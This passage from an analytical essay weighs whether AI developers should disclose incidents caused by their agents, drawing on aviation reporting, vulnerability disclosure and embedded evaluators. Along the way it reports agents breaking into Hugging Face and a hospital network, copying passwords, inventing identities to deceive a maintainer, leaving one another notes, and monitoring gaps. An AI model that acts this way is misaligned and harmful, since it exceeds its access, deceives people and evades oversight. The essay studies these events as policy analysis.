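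These figures probably overstate the cost of disclosure, because investors learn about the breach when the company announces it. Part of the 0.6 per cent is investors' estimate of what the breach will cost in repairs and lawsuits. The company would have paid much of that even if it had said nothing.

A study of American mines avoids this problem. The Dodd-Frank Act requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public, so the law only put them where investors would see them. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to do this. In one version of the study, safety citations and injuries each fell by about 11 per cent. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, reports a 13 per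 cent fall in injuries in another version. Productivity also fell, which suggests that the safer methods were less productive.

*Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early version of the study, reports that investors did react when a company disclosed an order about an imminent danger. The company lost 0.39 per cent of its value on average, or $3.9 million for a company worth $1 billion. These losses may partly explain why the mines became safer, since managers who expect investors to notice a citation will try harder to avoid one. Romanosky and colleagues cite a similar pattern from when American companies first had to publish their toxic emissions. The companies' shares fell by 0.3 per cent on the day, and those with the largest falls later cut their emissions the most.

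A developer calculating the expected value of a warning should subtract the reputation it would lose from the harm the warning would avert. If losing reputation would also make the developer keep its agents under better control, it should count the later incidents this would prevent as a further benefit.

Government inspectors issue the citations to mines, so a mine cannot reduce them just by keeping worse records, but outsiders rarely have an inspector's access to an AI developer's logs. If publicity made developers record fewer incidents, the published totals would fall just as they would if their agents had become safer.

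### What is known about AI companies

No published survey appears to have asked the same people about OpenAI or Anthropic before and after the disclosures of summer 2026, and there are no public figures on how many customers left because of them. Even if a survey had found a fall in trust, the cause would be hard to identify, because people heard about the incidents, the delays and the admissions within the same few weeks. OpenAI's reputation may have suffered because its agents broke into Hugging Face, because it kept quiet about the German wiki, or because it then disclosed several more cases.

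The nearest evidence comes from investors. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a finding by Jiang and others that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk of it. Investors may be reacting to the surprise as well as the failure. But companies that disclose such risks may also be larger or have milder incidents, and a general warning in a financial filing is very different from a report of a particular break-in. Allmendinger and colleagues also mention AI providers whose systems made more errors for some groups of people than for others, and who narrowed these gaps after an independent audit published them.

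Companies themselves report so few incidents that researchers have little to study, and those who predict lasting damage from disclosure are mostly guessing.

The best-known testimony from staff comes from OpenAI employees who felt pressed to keep quiet about the wiki and talked to Reuters instead, so secrecy can evidently damage employees' loyalty too. But only a few people gave this account, and it doesn't establish whether their colleagues became more or less willing to report problems internally. A developer could find out fairly easily by counting internal reports before and after it began publishing incidents, though it would have to allow for changes in the number of incidents.

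Gailmard and colleagues worry that a very broad or vague duty to report could discourage people from taking part or overwhelm regulators with poor reports. They would at first require reports only of narrowly defined, severe events and leave the rest voluntary. Their argument is sensible and draws on experience in other industries, but they do not claim to have measured the effect. But Edwards's results suggest that even a narrow duty may not protect candour enough, because homicides seem to have risen after *Tarasoff*, which applied only to grave threats.

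### How long the loss lasts, and what silence costs

How quickly a loss of trust fades can matter more than whether it is certain. In the worked example, silence had the higher expected value because a permanent loss of 1 unit of trust a year, discounted at 10 per cent, outweighed the 6 units of harm that disclosure would avert.

If a fraction *f* of the yearly loss disappears each year and the discount rate is *r*, the total is 1 ÷ (*r* + *f*).

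| Share of the loss that fades each year | Total trust cost | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 | Silence |
| A tenth | 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 | Disclosure |
| Half | 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 | Disclosure |

So the case for silence in this example fails if people's distrust fades by even a tenth each year. Share prices fall only briefly after data breaches, which suggests that investors' distrust fades much faster than that. Partners and staff may take longer to recover, and nobody seems to have followed a developer's partners for long enough to find out.

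Silence can also damage trust if the secret comes out. On the earlier figures, disclosure reduces trust by 10 units and exposure by 16, so silence is no better for trust once the chance of exposure reaches 10 ÷ 16, or 62.5 per cent.

The figure of 16 depends on the assumption that people mind concealment more than the failure itself. Kachalia and colleagues offer some support for this, mentioning surveys in which patients seemed more likely to sue if they sensed a lack of openness. A more direct test would be to show people the same AI incident, sometimes as an admission by the developer and sometimes as a journalist's discovery, and compare how much they trusted the company afterwards. But that would measure first impressions of an unfamiliar company, and a hospital that has relied on a developer for years might react differently.

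The chance of exposure is also easy to underestimate. If California's count is right, most of OpenAI's incidents stayed hidden from the public, at least until the state's lawyers asked for the total. But incidents tend to come out together, as several of OpenAI's did after outsiders exposed the wiki.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer is hiding 50 incidents, that each has a separate 1 per cent chance of discovery, and that any one discovery leads to an inquiry that uncovers the rest. The chance that all of them come to light is then 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39.5 per cent, although a manager who looks at one incident by itself sees a 1 per cent risk. The expected loss from hiding an incident is therefore about 0.395 × 16 = 6.3 units. The loss from disclosing it is 10 units, which is 3.7 more, but that difference is smaller than the 6 units of harm the warning would avert.

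A cautious manager could argue the opposite, that disclosing one incident may prompt the inquiry that uncovers the other 49, as OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face prompted questions in Congress. A developer with many undisclosed incidents therefore has more to fear from its first honest report than a developer with none, and the risk grows with each incident it conceals.

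## Telling some people but not everyone

A developer that fears publicity can still write privately to one hospital. It can limit who hears about an incident, leave out details that would help an attacker, or delay a public announcement until the danger has passed. If such limits preserve most of the trust and prevent most of the harm, developers will seldom have to choose between the two. Aviation and software security have long experience with limited disclosure.

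### How American pilots report near misses

On 1 December 1974 a Trans World Airlines jet hit a mountain in northern Virginia, killing 92 people. According to NASA, the crew had misunderstood air traffic control, and six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The airlines had no way of sharing that experience.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began asking for reports of near misses in 1975, but nobody sent any, according to Linda Connell, who later ran the scheme that replaced it (General Aviation News, 2012). Pilots would not admit their mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences. Pilots' groups also believed that the FAA had manipulated or omitted data in an earlier study of near collisions, according to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980).

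In 1976 the FAA handed the job to NASA, which understood aviation but could not punish pilots. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current procedure:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a report. The form has a strip with the sender's name and contact details.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If so, it passes the report on with the names still in it. Crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes.
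3. With any other report, NASA may contact the sender to ask questions. It then stamps the strip, returns it as a receipt without keeping a copy, and deletes anything else that could identify the people involved.
4. If the danger is urgent, NASA promptly sends the anonymous version to the FAA and others who need it.

A pilot who broke a rule can use the receipt to avoid a fine or a suspension if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a sign of incompetence. The FAA must also have found no other violation by her in the previous five years, and she must have sent her report within ten days. The FAA may still record the violation, and it may pursue her using evidence from another source.

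The original immunity was broader, because one person's report protected everybody involved in the incident. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish this "blanket immunity" because the agency thought it prevented proper enforcement. Pilots' groups objected, and Eisenbraun reports that Bond settled for a compromise.

It makes sense that the scheme excludes accidents and crimes. Investigators usually hear about a crash anyway, so they have little need to offer immunity in exchange for information, and they need names to establish what happened. If the scheme covered crimes, a smuggler could protect himself by reporting his own smuggling. NASA (2017) describes the scheme as complementing other reporting systems and concentrating on the events that precede serious accidents.

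By 2017 NASA had received more than 1.3 million reports, and the FAA says nobody's confidentiality has been breached while NASA has run the scheme. An early alert led a major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slippery in the rain. The number of reports is good evidence that people will admit mistakes to a body that cannot punish them, but it does not show how many crashes the scheme has prevented.

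Anonymity can make a warning less useful. When NASA began collecting aviation safety reports, aviation groups insisted that it remove the names of airlines and the make and model of aircraft from its data. A warning about a faulty part is much less helpful if it doesn't identify the aircraft that has the part. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* describes the limits set by confidentiality and immunity as an overriding factor in efforts to improve the system's alerts.

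A similar body for AI could have received a report from the OpenAI team that noticed agents leaving one another notes in May 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face was more like an accident, so under NASA's rules the body would have sent a report of it to investigators with the names included. Passengers on the United flight could have done little if told they had nearly hit a mountain, but a hospital can change a password that an agent has copied. It won't know to do so from an anonymous report that omits its name.

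### A duty to report that also protects the reporter

The American scheme is voluntary, but in the European Union, Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and other aviation staff to report certain kinds of dangerous event, usually through their employer. The employer must analyse the report and pass it to a national authority. In return, the regulation restricts the use of reports against the people who make them, unless those people committed wilful misconduct or flagrantly disregarded an obvious risk.

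Suppose a mechanic realises that she left a panel loose. If she keeps quiet, she breaks her duty to report and may face punishment when someone else finds the panel. If she reports it, she is protected. Reporting is therefore her safest choice, even though Kipnis worried that a duty to report would make people hide dangers. Andrew, the patient in Kipnis's case, gets no such benefit from telling his doctor about his infection. If the doctor tells Wilma, no promise of immunity can restore Andrew's privacy.

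Whoever drafts an AI version would have to decide whether it protects the company as well as its staff. Protecting an engineer does little harm to outsiders, but protecting the company from lawsuits could leave a hospital to pay for damage that the company's AI agent caused. A law could instead bar regulators from fining a developer for an honest mistake that it reports promptly, but still let the hospital claim compensation.

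### Telling the maker of faulty software first

Security researchers face a different problem when they find a flaw in a program that thousands of organisations use. If they publish it, attackers may exploit it before anyone can repair it. If they tell only the maker, the maker may do nothing. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* deals with both dangers:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maker.
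2. The maker confirms it and writes a fix, while the finder keeps quiet.
3. The two agree on a publication date, or the finder sets a deadline.
4. The maker releases the fix and the flaw becomes public, so that users know why they should install the update.
5. If the deadline passes without a fix, the finder may publish anyway.

The finder's silence is temporary and has a purpose. The deadline stops the maker from turning a short delay into permanent secrecy. OpenAI took the first step when it warned JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's product.

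The method works less well when a developer discovers a flaw in its own model, because no outsider knows about the flaw and so no outsider can enforce a deadline. OpenAI's track for complex cases has no fixed timetable, and a developer that sets its own deadline can also extend it. Models are also harder to repair. A software company can usually correct a faulty line of code, but a developer that trains a model not to deceive people may not know whether the training has worked until the model encounters an unfamiliar situation.

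### When publishing an incident helps attackers

A detailed public report of how an agent broke into a company can teach criminals how to do the same. Kolt and colleagues list this among the main difficulties for any reporting scheme. They also include the possibility that attackers will intercept a confidential report or that its intended recipient will misuse it.

An example with invented figures shows how much timing can matter. Suppose many organisations use a program with a security flaw. Attackers break into one organisation a week while few people know about the flaw, and would break into 20 a week once it was widely known if none of them protected themselves. The maker needs six weeks to write a fix. Half the organisations protect themselves as soon as they hear of the flaw, by disconnecting the program or installing the fix. The other half do so two weeks after the fix comes out.

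| | Break-ins if few attackers know the flaw | Break-ins if attackers already use it widely |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 10 a week for 8 weeks = 80 | 10 a week for 8 weeks = 80 |
| Publish with the fix | (1 × 6) + (10 × 2) = 26 | (20 × 6) + (10 × 2) = 140 |
| Never publish | 1 a week, indefinitely | 20 a week, indefinitely |

Waiting for the fix prevents 54 break-ins when few attackers know the flaw, but causes 60 more when attackers already know it, because then only the victims are uninformed. A developer often cannot tell whether attackers already know. If its own agent found the flaw without help, other people's agents may well have found it too.

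Delaying publication also achieves little if there is no fix. During the UK AI Security Institute's test, agents invented identities to win a software maintainer's trust. No update will stop people from trusting a plausible stranger, so holding the details back until a deadline would only delay imitators. The better solution is to publish the warning signs that maintainers should look for and leave out the instructions and prompts that produced the behaviour.

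Attackers may also learn less from such reports than developers fear. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which attackers strongly preferred cheap, reliable methods, such as fraudulent emails and stolen passwords, to sophisticated attacks on AI models. These studies suggest that a list of exposed passwords would be the most dangerous thing to publish, and that describing sophisticated attacks would carry less risk. However, they predate agents that can carry out complicated attacks cheaply.

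The risk of helping attackers is not a reason to keep an incident from the organisation it affected. A hospital has no reason to misuse information about how an agent entered its own network. Developers may also be tempted to call an embarrassing fact dangerous, so a developer that withholds information for this reason should identify the details that would help an attacker and publish the rest.

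### Sharing among developers and with governments

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, lets its members exchange information about safety and security. A developer could use it to warn the others about a flaw in a common testing method without alerting the public. But competitors that share information may worry about breaking antitrust law. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, proposes legal protection for sharing information about incidents, near misses and remedies, possibly through the Forum. The paper also recommends intermediaries that would collect reports from companies and governments and circulate them in anonymous or combined form, as similar bodies already do in cybersecurity.

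Anonymity is harder in AI than in aviation. A pilot who files a report is one of thousands, but there are only a few frontier AI developers, and Kolt and colleagues concede that readers may recognise a developer from the tests its report describes. They would remove the developer's name from some reports to competitors and outside experts, but give it to any government body that can keep the information secure. To encourage honest participation, they suggest that developers could pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they report in good faith.

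O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, propose a confidential route to government, based loosely on vulnerability disclosure. Developers and researchers who discover dangerous abilities in a model, such as hacking or designing pathogens, would report them to a coordinator inside the American government, even if no incident had happened. The coordinator would pass the important reports to agencies that can act on them, so that those agencies had as much time as possible to prepare before the public heard.

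In one of the paper's examples, a developer finds before release that its model is good at attacking computer systems, and the government and the developer use that ability to strengthen critical infrastructure. This is an attractive use of a delay because it makes the people at risk safer even though nobody has told them about the danger. However, it depends on the government reaching the right systems in time. A small clinic that no agency thinks to protect would get neither protection nor a warning.

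### What evaluators inside a company may publish

Outside evaluators have begun working inside developers' offices. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. One had left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that evaluators with an employee's access can prevent incidents as well as investigate them. The paper also describes four levels of publication.

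| What evaluators publish | What the public can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | The developer faces no public pressure |
| A statement that a review took place | The developer, the purpose and the dates | Readers may assume that all was well |
| A summary | The main findings, the access given, the limits and the recommendations | Readers cannot judge the evidence |
| A detailed report | The methods, evidence and open questions as well | It takes more work and may expose weaknesses |

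An agreement can also contain an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings, so that the public learns only the purpose and dates of the review. Such a clause may persuade a reluctant developer to let evaluators in, but it also lets the developer see the findings before deciding whether to block them. Readers who know about the clause might reasonably suspect that the findings were bad if none appear. That gives a developer with good results a reason to publish them, and makes the clause less useful for hiding bad ones. But a developer can claim that it blocked a report to protect trade secrets, and readers cannot check whether that is true.

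Redactions can have much the same effect. In the review of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the agreed description of the review's scope and terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed narrower rights. A developer could remove information that is commercially sensitive, legally privileged, important to security or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. This is an improvement, but "commercially sensitive" could cover a lot, including the fact that an agent had broken into a customer's network.

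Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least quarterly, with evaluators controlling the text and stating whether any redaction affects their conclusions. They warn that developers may press evaluators to leave a near miss out of a summary because it did no harm, even when it revealed a serious weakness.

They also want a way to raise urgent concerns with someone in authority, starting with a senior employee responsible for safety, then the board, and in exceptional cases the government. This list doesn't include the organisation at risk. An evaluator who learned that an agent had copied a hospital's passwords could tell everyone on it without the hospital finding out. A contract could fix this by letting the evaluator notify the hospital if the developer had not done so within, say, three days.

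### Recipients who cannot act and evaluators who need access

A confidential report helps outsiders only if the recipient can act on it. NASA, which receives confidential reports about aviation safety, cannot order an airport to repair a runway, but it can alert the FAA, which regulates aviation. The division of labour for AI is less settled. The Future Society observes that government AI safety institutes have much of the technical expertise but no enforcement powers, while regulators with legal powers often lack the expertise to use them. Giving the institutes such powers might not help, because developers let them examine unreleased models voluntarily and might stop. O'Brien and colleagues add that nobody in government is clearly responsible for some dangers specific to AI, such as models that deceive people or act on their own.

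Evaluators have a similar problem. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that people who depend on a developer for future work may soften their findings. They suggest rotating staff, disclosing conflicts of interest and making evaluators wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed. These measures deal with personal ties to the developer, but a developer that dislikes an honest report can still choose another evaluator next time. Charnock and colleagues also admit that developers might be less willing to give evaluators access if evaluators could go to the government.

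Promises of confidentiality can also fail. A court may order the release of incident reports or board minutes that a developer has shared with an evaluator. *Beyond Predictable Paths* reports experts' warnings that incident reports may leak and that attackers may target the reporting system. A central archive of unrepaired flaws in the most capable AI systems would be an obvious target for spies and criminals. That is a good reason to send full technical details to few recipients and to delete them once they are no longer needed, as NASA does with names.

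### Which view each model satisfies

The American aviation scheme comes closest to the strict view. NASA conceals who reported a near miss, however dangerous it was, but can still warn others about the danger because the warning rarely depends on the name. Kipnis's doctor could not so easily have warned Wilma without identifying the patient, because she would have guessed whose infection the call was about. The scheme departs from the strict view by sending reports of accidents and crimes to investigators with the names included, but it announces these exceptions in advance, as Kipnis requires of any profession that intends to make them.

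The exceptions also give the scheme a threshold, but it depends on what has happened, not on how likely future harm is. The European regulation fits the threshold view better because it requires reports of sufficiently dangerous events even if nobody was hurt. Neither system satisfies the risk-creator view, because both send information to people who can make flying safer in general but don't require an airline to tell passengers that their lives were in danger.

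Vulnerability disclosure is closer to the risk-creator view, because everyone who uses the faulty program can eventually learn about the fault, and the delay in telling them needs a justification. But users still remain uninformed while the maker works on a fix, which is hard to defend if they could protect themselves in the meantime.

A developer whose agent has entered a hospital's network through a previously unknown software flaw can combine these methods. The developer can tell the hospital immediately, tell the software's maker the same day, and publish an account once a fix is available. That satisfies the risk-creator view for the hospital, and the threshold view if the danger is serious. It can also satisfy the strict view if the messages leave out any partner's secrets and the name of the engineer who reported the problem. The conflict remains for other organisations that use the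 faulty software, because the developer may be unable to warn them without also alerting attackers.
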